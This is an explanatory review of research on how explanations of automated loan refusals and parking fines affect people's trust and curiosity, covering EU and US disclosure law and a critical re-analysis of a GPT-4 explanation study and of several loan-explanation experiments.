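# Explanations of Automated Decisions in Lending and Public-Sector Fines: Their Effect on Trust and the Role of the Domain

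## What an explanation of an automated decision is, and how trust and curiosity are measured

Banks use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, and public authorities use them to issue fines, grant permits and select benefit claims for review. An automated decision is a decision about a person that an algorithm makes wholly or mainly. The decision subject is the person it concerns, such as the loan applicant or the fined driver. The bank or authority often gives a reason with the decision. Researchers have run experiments, many of them between 2018 and 2024, on how such reasons affect the trust and curiosity of the people who read them.

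How explanations affect trust may depend on the domain, meaning the setting of the decision. Lending and administrative fines are useful to compare because a borrower asks a private company for money, while a public authority fines a driver who did not request a decision.

### Four notices for two decisions

In one invented case, an applicant asks a bank for €10,000. The bank's model scores every application between 0 and 1,000, and the bank refuses everyone below 600. This applicant gets 570. In a second invented case, a driver's car stands for forty minutes in a bay for permit holders. A camera reads the number plate, software finds no permit for it, and the council's system sends out a €60 fine. Each person could receive any of four texts.

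| | Refused loan | Parking fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bare notice of the outcome | "We have refused your application for a loan of €10,000." | "You must pay a fine of €60." |
| Statement of the rule applied | "We lend only to applicants who score 600 or more. You scored 570." | "Between 9:00 and 18:00 only permit holders may park in Mill Street. The fine for parking there without a permit is €60." |
| Feature-importance explanation | "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 55 points for existing debts, 20 for a short time in your job and 15 for a missed payment. You gained 20 for income." | "The location of your car, the time of day and the lack of a permit each counted for a third of the decision." |
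| Counterfactual explanation | "Had your existing repayments been €420 a month instead of €600, we would have approved the loan." | "Had you held a permit, or parked after 18:00, you would not have received a fine." |

The bare notice contains no explanation, and experimenters use it mainly as a baseline. The rule gives the driver nearly the whole explanation, with only the facts left to check, but the borrower learns only that the score was too low, not why.

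A feature-importance explanation lists the facts that went into the decision and how much each counted ("feature" is the machine-learning word for such a fact). The bank can read these weights off the formula of a simple model, but it needs a separate method to estimate them for a complex one. A popular method is SHAP. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way of splitting a model's output into contributions that add up. If the average applicant scores 640, the borrower's contributions must bring that to 570: 640 − 55 − 20 − 15 + 20 = 570. To find the contribution of one fact, SHAP adds the facts to the model one at a time, records how much the score changes when that fact is added, and averages this change over all possible orders. Another method, LIME, builds a simpler model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to the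 one being explained.

The driver got the parking fine only because all three conditions held. If the comparison is a car that meets none of them, this method therefore attributes a third of the decision to each condition, which is correct but of little use.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for another outcome. There are usually several candidates (the borrower might also have got the loan after two more years in the same job), so someone must choose which to show. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of an applicant of 55 who learns that the bank would have approved the loan at 50 or younger. The applicant cannot act on this, so Górski distinguishes it from "actionable recourse", an explanation that names a step the person can take, such as cancelling some credit cards. The explanation about age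 is still useful as evidence of age discrimination that the applicant could bring to court.

State and colleagues showed legal experts feature-importance and counterfactual-style explanations of an automated credit decision, then collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The sample was very small, and the experts were judging compliance with data-protection law, but their difficulty is a reason not to assume that lay borrowers understand what the designer meant to convey.

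### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle the applicant to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot write only that the applicant missed the qualifying score, so the rule statement in the table would not comply. But the official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and it states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The notice is therefore a feature-importance explanation without the weights, and it need not include a counterfactual.

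In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone. The Court of Justice clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company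 that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A lender cannot easily avoid these duties by having an employee make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, cites the Court's 2023 ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a broader right to demand a clear explanation of a credit assessment if automated processing played any part in it. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes.

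The GDPR also covers a public authority that issues fines by machine alone, but the authority's main duty to give reasons is older and applies whether or not a computer made the decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's own institutions to give reasons for their decisions, while national authorities follow national laws, which differ. French law requires an authority that imposes a sanction to state its legal and factual grounds. A German notice of a regulatory fine must name the act, the time and place, the provision and the evidence, but does not have to give further reasons. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes impose one. Where the duty exists, a driver who is fined can expect to be told roughly the rule and the facts.

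Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a further right to an explanation, but it is unclear whether that right applies yet. The official text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on "high-risk" systems from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. An amendment of July 2026, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept that date and did not change Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, another law firm's briefing, reads the amendment as leaving the timing of everything it does not specifically address unchanged. On its face, then, the right has applied since August. But the amendment also postponed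 three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank or authority could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until then, and the amendment does not settle the point. This makes little difference to the two examples here. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right, which in Górski's view excludes credit scoring, and Annex III has no entry for parking fines. The timing matters more for welfare benefits, which Annex III does cover.

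### Trust and three things that resemble it

These laws aim to help people understand decisions and give them the chance to object. Many experiments measure trust instead. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that the papers used the word "trust" over a hundred times each on average, although only about a tenth of them focused on it. Its meaning ranged from the technical reliability of a system to confidence in the institution behind it.

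Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a system or institution. Researchers usually measure it by asking how far people agree with a statement such as "I would be comfortable letting this system decide on my next loan application." Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of how competent, honest and well-meaning the system or institution is. A typical item is "This system is good at telling who can repay a loan." The distinction goes back to the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who argued in 1995 that a willingness to be vulnerable is distinct from the qualities that might justify it.

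Reliance is a behaviour, such as a borrower accepting a refusal instead of asking for a review, or a driver paying a fine without contesting it. Informational fairness is a person's judgement that they received an adequate and truthful account of how the decision was made, as in the statement "The council explained its decision to me thoroughly and honestly." An explanation bears most directly on informational fairness, so one would expect that measure to change first.

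A person can easily score high on one of the four measures (trust, reliance, perceived competence and informational fairness) and low on another, so an experiment that finds an effect on one has not shown an effect on the others. A driver who thinks the council is incompetent may still pay a €60 fine because challenging it would take an afternoon, which is high reliance with low trust. A customer of thirty years may trust the bank completely but resent a one-line refusal, which is high trust with low informational fairness. The reverse happens when a council explains with complete candour that it fines people under a rule the driver considers absurd. A borrower can rate a model as highly competent but refuse to depend on it for a mortgage, since even a rare mistake would mean losing a home.

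More trust is also good only if the system deserves it. Suppose a bank refuses loans to 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and everyone wrongly refused who asks for a review gets the loan. When the bank sends a notice with no explanation, 300 people ask for a review, including 60 of the 100. If the bank adds a soothing explanation that halves the requests in both groups, only 150 people ask. A survey would probably show that trust has risen, but 30 people would miss out on loans they would otherwise have received. A more revealing explanation might also reduce requests to 150, but with 90 of them from wrongly refused applicants, because they could now spot the mistake. A researcher who only counted requests for review would see no difference between the two explanations.

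In the CK case, the Vienna court that made the referral saw clear signs that the information CK had received was false, according to the full judgment on BAILII, a free database of case law. That information showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had rated CK as unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert proposed that the company also give CK a list of scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check the explanation against other cases. Participants in experiments hardly ever get such a list. They read a text that the researchers wrote, and a rise in their trust is evidence that the text persuaded them, but not that their trust is justified.

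### Curiosity as an answer and as an act

Curiosity here means the wish to know why a decision or event occurred. The easiest way to measure it is with a questionnaire item such as "I would like to know more about why the bank refused my application." Researchers can also observe behavior. They can put the reasons behind a button and count how many people click, time how long people read, or charge a small fee for the explanation and see who pays.

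Questionnaires and clicks are both imperfect measures of curiosity. Saying yes on a questionnaire takes almost no effort, so stated curiosity probably overstates how much trouble people would take to learn more. Clicking takes some effort, but people also click for other reasons. A borrower may want to improve the next application, and a driver may be looking for grounds to appeal. Changes in curiosity are also hard to interpret. If people report less curiosity after reading an explanation, it may have satisfied or bored them. If they report more, it may have raised an interesting question or left an obvious one unanswered. The score alone cannot separate these cases, so a fall in curiosity, unlike a fall in deserved trust, is not necessarily a failure.

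### How an experiment isolates the effect of an explanation

Comparing bank customers who asked for a counterfactual explanation with customers who did not may not show whether the explanation raises trust. Customers who ask may already be more suspicious, so a difference in trust could reflect their suspicion as well as the explanation. Suspicion would then be a confound, which is a difference between the groups, other than the one under study, that affects the result.

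Random assignment is the standard remedy. A computer gives each participant an equal chance of seeing the explanation or only the notice. With enough participants, the two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of people who are suspicious, in debt or bored, even if the researchers don't know which of these traits matter.

In a between-group design, each participant sees only one version. In a within-person design, each participant sees several, such as a refusal with an explanation and one without, and the researchers compare that person's answers. This needs fewer people because differences in temperament cancel out. However, participants can guess what the study is about, and the first case affects how they judge the second. Researchers vary the order to limit this effect. A between-group study is closer to real life, where a borrower gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with.

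People usually answer on a rating scale, say from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers average several items into a score. Whether a difference of half a point is large depends on how much scores vary between people. If scores typically lie about 1.5 points from the average, half a point is a third of that spread, which is noticeable but not large. Researchers often also adjust for covariates, which are measured background factors such as age or general confidence in banks. In a randomised experiment, this mostly makes the estimate more precise, but it can distort the estimate if the explanation itself changes the factor. For example, adjusting for how well people understood the decision would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

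The claim that the domain matters for explanations is a claim about an interaction, meaning that the size or direction of an explanation's effect differs between, say, loans and fines. This is easily confused with the simpler claim that people trust one domain more than the other. The invented averages below, on a seven-point trust scale, show the difference.

| | Loan, bare notice | Loan, explained | Fine, bare notice | Fine, explained |
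|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect in both domains | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Effect depends on the domain | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the upper row, people trust the council more than the bank with or without an explanation, and the explanation adds one point in each domain. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, (4.0 − 3.0) − (5.5 − 4.5) = 0. In the lower row, the explanation raises trust in the bank by one point but does not change trust in the council, so the interaction is (4.0 − 3.0) − (4.5 − 4.5) = 1. Biały and colleagues concluded from their review that attitudes to AI are highly sensitive to the domain. This is good evidence for gaps like the one between the bank (3.0) and the council (4.5) without an explanation, but it is no evidence that explanations work differently in the two domains.

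Interactions are also hard to detect. With equal groups, an estimate of the interaction is twice as uncertain as an estimate of the explanation's average effect across both domains, so researchers need about four times as many participants to detect an interaction of the same size. In a small study, an explanation's effect can be statistically significant in one domain and not in the other, even when there is no evidence that the two effects differ. Suppose the explanation raises trust by 0.4 points for loans and 0.3 for fines, each with a margin of error of 0.36. Only the loan effect is statistically significant, but the two effects differ by just 0.1, with a margin of error of about 0.5, so researchers would be wrong to conclude that explanations work only for loans. Even when an interaction holds up, researchers still don't know which of the many differences between a loan and a fine produced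 it.

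## One user study of delivery delays, parking fines and loans

In one experiment, participants rated explanations that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had written about pizza deliveries, parking fines and loans. The experiment measured both trust and curiosity. Dirk Fahland, Fabiana Fournier and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology and IBM Research released the study as a preprint in 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 as *How well can a large language model explain business processes as perceived by users?*

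All of these explanations were about delays. Those for fines covered why fines for cars in hazardous places took so long to process, and those for loans covered why the bank's offers came late. No participant read why an officer had fined a driver or why a bank had refused an applicant. An explanation of a delay can help a manager speed up the office, but it gives a driver no reason to accept or contest a €60 fine. For this reason alone, the study is weak evidence about explanations of automated decisions.

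Fahland and colleagues concluded that giving GPT-4 more information made its explanations seem more faithful to the facts but harder to understand, and that the gain in faithfulness depended on trust and curiosity. Their published figures firmly support only part of this, namely that the fines explanation became much harder to understand.

### What the researchers gave GPT-4

The researchers' software starts from an event log, a table in which each row records a case, a step in that case and the time of the step. It extracts three kinds of information from the log, which the researchers call process, causal and feature-importance knowledge. Their worked example is about parking fines. An officer checks whether a car is parked somewhere hazardous, such as on a sidewalk or a crosswalk. If it is, the officer submits an extended fine and calls a tow truck. The log is simulated, and 249 of its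 cases took this route.

Process knowledge is the order of the steps. In the log, officers submitted the fine and then called the truck. Causal knowledge is which steps must wait for others. The software infers this from the timing of the steps, and it found that the call did not depend on the fine, so an officer could do both at once. Feature-importance knowledge lists the facts that make a step longer or shorter, with a weight for each. For the time taken to submit the fine, filling out the hazardous circumstances had a weight of 0.9, and the driver's credits had a weight of 0.2. For the tow truck, the choice of towing company had a weight of 0.6. A bank's feature-importance explanation of a refusal has the same form, except that its weights account for the outcome of a decision instead of the length of a step.

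Causal knowledge can change the explanation. Suppose the paperwork takes 20 minutes and the truck arrives 50 minutes after the call. If the officer has to finish the paperwork before calling, the case takes 70 minutes, and shorter paperwork would speed it up. If the officer can call first, the case takes 50 minutes, and shorter paperwork would save nothing. A language model given only the order of the steps and the weight of 0.9 might well attribute the delay to the paperwork.

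The software turns the chosen information into structured text and puts it in a prompt with the question, and GPT-4 writes the explanation. *Why are my Pizzas late?*, a workshop abstract by Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2023), had presented an early version of the idea. The abstract describes storing a log as a graph that links each event to its case and to the next event. The experiment compared two inputs on each topic.

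| Topic | Smaller input | Larger input |
|---|---|---|
| Late pizza deliveries | Feature importance | Feature importance and process |
| Slow processing of parking fines | Feature importance and process | Feature importance, process and causal |
| Slow loan offers | Process | Process and causal |

The researchers simulated the data on deliveries and fines and took the loan data from a public log. They predicted that the larger input would make GPT-4's explanation seem more faithful and easier to understand.

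### What the participants read and rated

The researchers recruited computer science graduate students at Eindhoven, employees of IBM Research and members of a Reddit survey forum. Fifty people responded, and 49 consented and finished. Nearly half were over 45. The group suited the researchers' purpose, since they wanted people from information technology, who might use such a tool at work. But none of the participants had a fine or a loan at stake in the study.

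The study randomly assigned each participant to one of two groups. Both groups answered questions on all three topics but read different GPT-4 explanations. Comparisons within a topic are therefore between two groups of people, while comparisons of fines with loans use answers from the same people.

For each topic, participants read a description of the process, the question, an explanation written by the researchers and then GPT-4's explanation. The researchers called their own explanation the "ground truth" and told participants to judge GPT-4's against it, so that nobody would rely on a wrong answer. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the task different from the situation of people who receive real decisions. A borrower who is refused a loan has no correct explanation to compare with the bank's, and can only guess whether the bank's reasons are true.

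Participants then rated 24 statements from 1 to 7. Nine measured fidelity, or how faithful the explanation seemed to the facts, based on whether it was complete and truthful and gave the causes of the delay. Another nine measured interpretability, or how easy the explanation was to understand, based on whether it was clear and compact and fitted the reader's own grasp of the problem. Three statements were about curiosity and three were about trust.

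The authors chose these statements from 40 candidates they had written, five for each of eight qualities. They asked 15 judges, in three rounds of five, to match each statement to a quality. They reworded some of the statements that the judges misplaced and kept the best three for each quality. The judges put the final trust and curiosity statements in the right category 96% of the time, but did so only 47% of the time for the comprehensibility statements, which they often took to be about clarity.

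The study also reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to related statements move together. A value near 1 means the statements probably measure the same thing. Alpha was 0.81 for fidelity, 0.80 for interpretability, 0.90 for trust and 0.92 for curiosity. For the three statements on compactness it was 0.49, below the usual minimum of about 0.6. Compactness makes up a third of the interpretability score, so that score is a little rough, though consistent enough to use.

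All three trust statements were about "the LLM tool", meaning GPT-4 as a writer of explanations. One was "I feel secure in relying on the LLM tool for correct explanations." The authors did not measure trust in the parking authority or the bank, which could differ from trust in the tool.

### How the larger input changed the ratings

The researchers removed two participants whose answers hardly varied, then compared the two groups among the remaining 47. In the fines case, average interpretability was 3.63 with the smaller input and 2.56 with the larger one. If the input made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than once in a thousand studies (p < 0.001). Fidelity was higher with the larger input, at 3.71 against 3.23, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten (p = 0.107). In the loan case, fidelity was 3.62 with the smaller input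 and 4.05 with the larger one (p = 0.16), while interpretability was nearly the same, at 3.25 and 3.31 (p = 0.81). Only one of these eight averages is above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not rate GPT-4 very highly with either input.

The authors then ran an analysis of covariance, which adjusts the two groups' averages for covariates, here trust and curiosity. This time they reported a significant effect in all four comparisons. The table gives the adjusted averages, the published F values, and an approximate t value for the effect of the input alone.

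| | Smaller input | Larger input | Difference | Published F | Approximate t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines, fidelity | 3.31 | 3.62 | +0.31 | 3.67 | 1.1 |
| Fines, interpretability | 3.73 | 2.45 | −1.28 | 9.84 | −5.2 |
| Loans, fidelity | 3.65 | 4.02 | +0.37 | 19.16 | 1.9 |
| Loans, interpretability | 3.31 | 3.27 | −0.04 | 10.56 | −0.2 |

The published F values test whether the input, trust and curiosity together predict the ratings, not whether the input has an effect of its own. An F value compares the variation that a statistical model explains with the variation left over. The 3 in the reported F(3,44) is the number of factors in the model. Because the model includes all three factors, F can be large even if the input contributes nothing. A researcher who predicted people's weight from their height, sex and favourite colour would also get a large F, without having shown that colour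 matters.

The last row of the table is the clearest case. The two loan explanations differ by only 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, yet F is 10.56 (p ≈ 0.001). The authors took this as evidence of a substantial effect of the input. Nearly all of that effect must come from trust and curiosity.

The published effect sizes point the same way. For the fidelity of the loan explanation, the effect size is 0.572, which means that the whole model accounts for 57% of the variation in the ratings. Before the adjustment, the input alone accounted for 4%. (The effect sizes also imply that the 44 in F(3,44) should be 43, which is what 47 participants would give. That slip changes nothing.)

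The effect of the input itself can be estimated from the adjusted averages and their standard errors, which measure how much an average typically varies by chance. For the interpretability of the fines explanation, the standard errors are 0.17 and 0.18. The standard error of the difference is about √(0.17² + 0.18²) = 0.248, and t is the difference divided by this, 1.28 / 0.248 ≈ 5.2. With 47 people, a t value above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant.

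All the t values here are approximated this way. The method gives results close to the authors' own tests when applied to the unadjusted averages, so it seems sound. It may overstate t somewhat for the adjusted averages, because the adjustment adds uncertainty when the groups differ in trust or curiosity.

By this estimate, the larger input made the fines explanation harder to understand. The evidence on fidelity is weaker. The gain for fines (about 1.1) could easily be chance, the gain for loans (about 1.9) falls just short of significance, and the gain for pizza deliveries (about 2.0) is right at the threshold. Three gains in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, so more information may well help a little. The study was also too small to detect modest effects reliably. With about 23 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an unadjusted difference in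 fidelity only if the difference was around 0.8 points, roughly twice the size of the observed differences.

The authors also describe a trade-off in all three topics, with fidelity rising and interpretability falling. The loan figures don't show one, since interpretability rose by 0.06 points before the adjustment and fell by only 0.04 after it. For deliveries, they report that interpretability fell less than fidelity rose. The case for a trade-off therefore depends mostly on the fines explanation.

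### Trust and curiosity as background factors

Participants who trusted GPT-4 more rated its explanations differently from those who trusted it less, especially on loans. For loans, trust had an effect size of 0.54 for fidelity, which means it accounted for 54% of the variation that the input and curiosity did not explain. The effect size for interpretability was 0.42. For parking fines, the effect sizes were 0.11 for fidelity and 0.14 for interpretability.

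Curiosity mattered less. In the loan case it had an effect size of 0.13 for fidelity, and the paper reports no such link with interpretability. Even the link with fidelity depends on the analysis. The published figures imply that curiosity adds about 7 percentage points to the variation explained if trust is already in the model, but only about 2 points if it is not. Effect sizes like these have no plus or minus sign, so they don't show whether more curious people gave higher or lower ratings.

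Fahland and colleagues treated trust and curiosity as attitudes that people brought to the study, and none of their hypotheses was about changing either. They looked at whether people who trusted GPT-4 also rated its explanations highly. Every participant read an explanation for every delay, so there was no group without explanations for comparison. These numbers are therefore not evidence that explanations affect trust, or that they affect it more in lending.

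Trust also may not have come first, because participants answered the trust statements after reading GPT-4's text. A good explanation may have raised their trust, or more trusting participants may have given higher ratings. Some of the link may even come from measuring the same opinion twice. Someone who has just judged an explanation truthful will probably also say they have confidence in GPT-4's explanations. A third of the judges who sorted the statements put one of the truthfulness statements under trust.

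The curiosity ratings have a similar problem. Participants had already read two explanations for a delay when they rated how much they wanted to know the reason for it. A low rating could mean that they were never curious, or that the explanations had already satisfied their curiosity. The researchers also measured curiosity only by questionnaire.

The adjusted averages are faint evidence that the explanations did affect these attitudes. In the fines case, the adjustment lowered both ratings from the group with the larger input (fidelity from 3.71 to 3.62, interpretability from 2.56 to 2.45) and raised both ratings from the other group. One would expect this if the group with the larger input reported more trust and trust goes with higher ratings. The same thing happened with loans, on a smaller scale, even though the other group now had the larger input. If one group had simply been more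 trusting by nature, the pattern should have reversed. The shifts are tiny and chance could easily explain them, but if they are real, adjusting for trust may have distorted the estimates.

Fahland and colleagues also claim that trust and curiosity "moderate" the effect of the input, and they warn that the gain in fidelity may disappear for people with little trust in GPT-4. This is a claim about an interaction, since the input would have to help trusting people more than distrustful ones. Testing it would have required two more terms in the model, one for the combination of input and trust and one for the combination of input and curiosity. The F statistic would then have 5 numerator degrees of freedom. Their model has only three terms and assumes that the input has the same effect on everyone.

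### Why the fines and loan results differ

Causal information seems to have affected interpretability differently for fines and loans. It lowered interpretability by 1.28 points for fines and by only 0.04 for loans. This difference of 1.24 points has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so it is probably not due to chance. Causal information raised the adjusted fidelity rating by similar amounts, 0.31 points for fines and 0.37 for loans.

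The domain is only one of several possible reasons for this result. In the fines case, GPT-4 received the causal information in addition to the order of the steps and a list of weights. In the loan case, it received the causal information in addition to the order of the steps alone. A text that combines three kinds of information may be hard to read in either domain. The delivery case doesn't help settle this, because the authors added process information and no causal information.

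The experiment also used only six GPT-4 texts, one for each input on each topic. Language models can write different answers to the same prompt, so a second run might have produced a shorter or clearer text about fines. Adding participants would have made the ratings of these six texts more precise, but it would not have better predicted how people would rate another text generated from the same prompts.

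The same doubt applies to the difference in how strongly trust was associated with the ratings. For fidelity, the gap between 0.54 for loans and 0.11 for fines is probably larger than chance would produce. People may well rely more on their general opinion of an AI tool when the subject is lending. But participants may have relied on their opinion of GPT-4 because this particular loan text was harder to check against the researchers' version.

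To isolate the effect of the domain, researchers would need to compare the same two inputs in every domain, use several texts for each, and recruit far more than 47 people. Fahland and colleagues acknowledge that they merged the choice of input with the choice of domain. They used the three topics to test three different additions to the prompt, not to compare fines with loans.

### Two inconsistencies in the published figures

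The paper labels the two fines groups inconsistently. In its list of inputs, group 1 had the smaller input and group 2 had the one with causal information, but its description of the experiment swaps them. The figures above follow the list. If the description is right, causal information made the fines explanation much easier to understand and seemingly less faithful, which would reverse the clearest result in the study.

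The list is more likely to be correct. The paper's conclusion that extra information raised fidelity and lowered interpretability fits the fines results only with the list's labels. A text with more ingredients is also plausibly harder to follow. Both questionnaires are online, so anyone can settle the question by comparing the two fines texts.

The other inconsistency is in the average ratings for each separate quality. The figures for truthfulness and for giving the causes are identical for pizza deliveries and loans, which is very unlikely for texts on different topics. Fidelity is the average of completeness, truthfulness and giving the causes, and the figures match the overall fidelity averages for loans but not those for deliveries. The loan figures were probably copied into the delivery rows by mistake. If so, the loan results stand, but the breakdown for deliveries is unreliable.

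### Limitations and later work

Fahland and colleagues list several limitations of their study. For practical reasons, they tested only a few combinations of inputs, and they never compared process information alone with process information plus feature importance. They used GPT-4 with one run and no further training, and they suggest testing a wider range of models. They did not let participants ask GPT-4 follow-up questions, so that everyone in a group would see the same text.

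While developing the software, they also tried telling GPT-4 to keep its answer to two or three sentences without losing accuracy, a simple remedy for explanations that are hard to understand. They left this instruction out of the experiment to keep the settings the same throughout. With it, the large loss of interpretability in the fines case might have been much smaller.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model, though some later work continues the technical side. A student thesis by van Oerle (2025), *Input Data Reduction on Natural Language Explanations of Business Processes*, is about reducing the data that a language model needs to explain a process. *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations* (2025) finds that explanations stay about as good when the model gets moderately less data. But a second language model scored the explanations, and the logs were artificial,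 so the result is not evidence of how people would react.

The closest later study, *Explanatory Capabilities of Large Language Models in Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, is about software that recommends what to do next in an ongoing case. Kubrak and colleagues had a language model explain these recommendations, using prompts based on questions that users typically ask. The explanations were detailed enough and helped users understand the recommendations, but they were weaker on the underlying reasons and did not always help users judge whether a recommendation deserved their trust.

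## Loan applicants given more detail, advice or a right of appeal

Researchers have studied refused loans in several experiments since 2021. Most participants read about a stranger whom a bank had turned down, but participants in one experiment imagined being refused themselves. In every experiment that compared refusals with and without an explanation, people felt better informed when they received one. There is less evidence on trust, because only two of the experiments that varied the explanation measured it, and one of those had 15 participants.

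### Four amounts of information about a refusal

*There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022) provides the stronger evidence on trust. Schoeffer and colleagues told participants that a finance company had refused someone a home loan. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups and gave the groups different amounts of information about the decision. Participants then rated the decision from 1 to 5.

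| Group | What participants read | Informational fairness | Perceived trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The company refused the loan and announced this electronically | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Facts | An automated system refused the loan, using eleven listed facts about the applicant | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Facts and ranking | The same, with the facts also ranked by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Facts, ranking and counterfactuals | The same, with three changes that would each have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 |

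One of the applicants was a single man with a degree and a good credit history. He earned $3,069 a month and wanted to borrow $71,000 over 40 years. In the ranking, credit history came first, the loan amount second and gender last. According to the counterfactuals, he would have got the loan with a co-applicant who earned at least $800 a month, with a term of 34 years or less, or with a property in a rural area. The researchers derived these explanations from a model they had trained on a public dataset of home loan decisions, so the texts resemble what a lender could send.

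The 397 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was about 26 and nearly half were students, so many of them had probably never applied for a home loan.

Ratings of informational fairness were 0.97 points higher with the fullest explanation than with the baseline, a large effect (about 0.9 standard deviations). Ratings of perceived trustworthiness were 0.50 points higher, a moderate effect (about 0.5 standard deviations). Both differences are statistically significant, and because people were randomly assigned to the texts, the texts caused them. No single addition raised trustworthiness significantly, though the ranking came close (p = 0.052). Adding the ranking and adding the counterfactuals each made a significant difference to informational fairness, but adding the list of facts did not.

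Unlike the other groups, the baseline group also never learned that a computer had made the decision, yet the questionnaire asked them about "the automated decision system". Comparing the group that read only the facts with the group that read everything avoids this problem, because both knew about the system. The group that read everything gave ratings 0.75 points higher for informational fairness and 0.41 points higher for trustworthiness, and both differences were still significant.

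An earlier experiment suggests that being told a decision was automated matters less than the explanation. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) gave 196 people the same full explanation of a refusal, but told half of them that a human had made the decision. Participants rated informational fairness slightly higher for the automated system (3.68 against 3.47, p = 0.017), and their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The two studies report the same average and spread for participants' knowledge of AI, to two decimal places, so they may share some participants and it would be unwise to count them as independent.

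### The link between feeling informed and trusting

Schoeffer and colleagues also tested whether explanations raise trust by making people feel better informed, using a structural equation model, which estimates several such links at once. Each step up in the amount of information raised informational fairness by 0.37 points, and each extra point of informational fairness went with 0.78 more points of trustworthiness. The model also includes a small direct link of −0.09 from information to trustworthiness. The total effect of one step on trustworthiness is therefore 0.37 × 0.78 − 0.09 = 0.20 points.

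The 0.37 and the 0.20 are effects of the randomly assigned texts. The 0.78 is only a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign how well informed people felt. People who generally think well of companies may give high ratings on both scales, and people who already trust the system may be more willing to call its explanation adequate.

Part of the correlation probably comes from the wording of the questionnaire. Three of the six statements about trustworthiness refer to the explanation or to the participant's understanding of it. One of them is that the participant knows the system is trustworthy "based on my understanding of the decision-making procedures". Participants who understood very little could hardly agree with that, whatever they thought of the system.

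The direct link of −0.09 would mean that, among people who felt equally well informed, those who had read more trusted the system slightly less. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that the longer texts revealed things people disliked, such as the use of gender. That is plausible, but the link could be negative even if the longer texts did no harm. Suppose two people both give informational fairness a 3, one after reading the bare notice and the other after reading the full explanation. The first is easier to satisfy, and easily satisfied people are probably more trusting to begin with.

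People who rated their own AI literacy one point higher also rated informational fairness 0.59 points higher and trustworthiness 0.44 points higher, on average. The researchers had expected this because they thought people who know how such systems work can get more out of an explanation. However, the literacy questions measured confidence as much as knowledge. One statement was "I understand what the term artificial intelligence means," and a person who readily agrees with that may also readily agree that they understand how the system refused a loan.

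### What readers still wanted to know

The researchers asked participants what information they would need to judge whether the procedure was fair. In the baseline group, 79% felt they had too little information. The share fell to 46% with the list of facts, 37% with the ranking and 22% with the counterfactuals. The researchers counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied, though some may have skipped it out of boredom.

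Of the loan experiments, this one also comes closest to measuring curiosity. The explanations seem to have answered more questions than they raised. People who saw the list of facts asked why the company used those facts and not others, such as earlier loans. People who saw the ranking asked what thresholds an applicant had to meet. In the group with counterfactuals, nobody still asked why the system had refused the loan, but one participant asked why a rural property would have helped.

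Many participants objected to the facts the system used. Most objections were that a fact had no bearing on whether someone could repay, and about a quarter were moral, mainly about gender, education and marital status. Participants often assumed that the system used gender to discriminate simply because it was on the list, and many felt better when they learned that it came last in the ranking. But a ranking doesn't show whether a fact helped or hurt the applicant, as one participant pointed out about being married.

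Some participants also thought that the explanations contradicted each other. The length of the loan was ninth of the eleven facts in the ranking, yet according to the counterfactual, a shorter loan would have led to approval. Both can be true, because the ranking describes the model's behaviour across all applicants, while the counterfactual concerns one person. Credit history was the most important fact overall, but the man in the example had a good one, so it is unlikely to be why he was refused. A lender that sends both texts would have to explain this, or borrowers may conclude that one of them is false.

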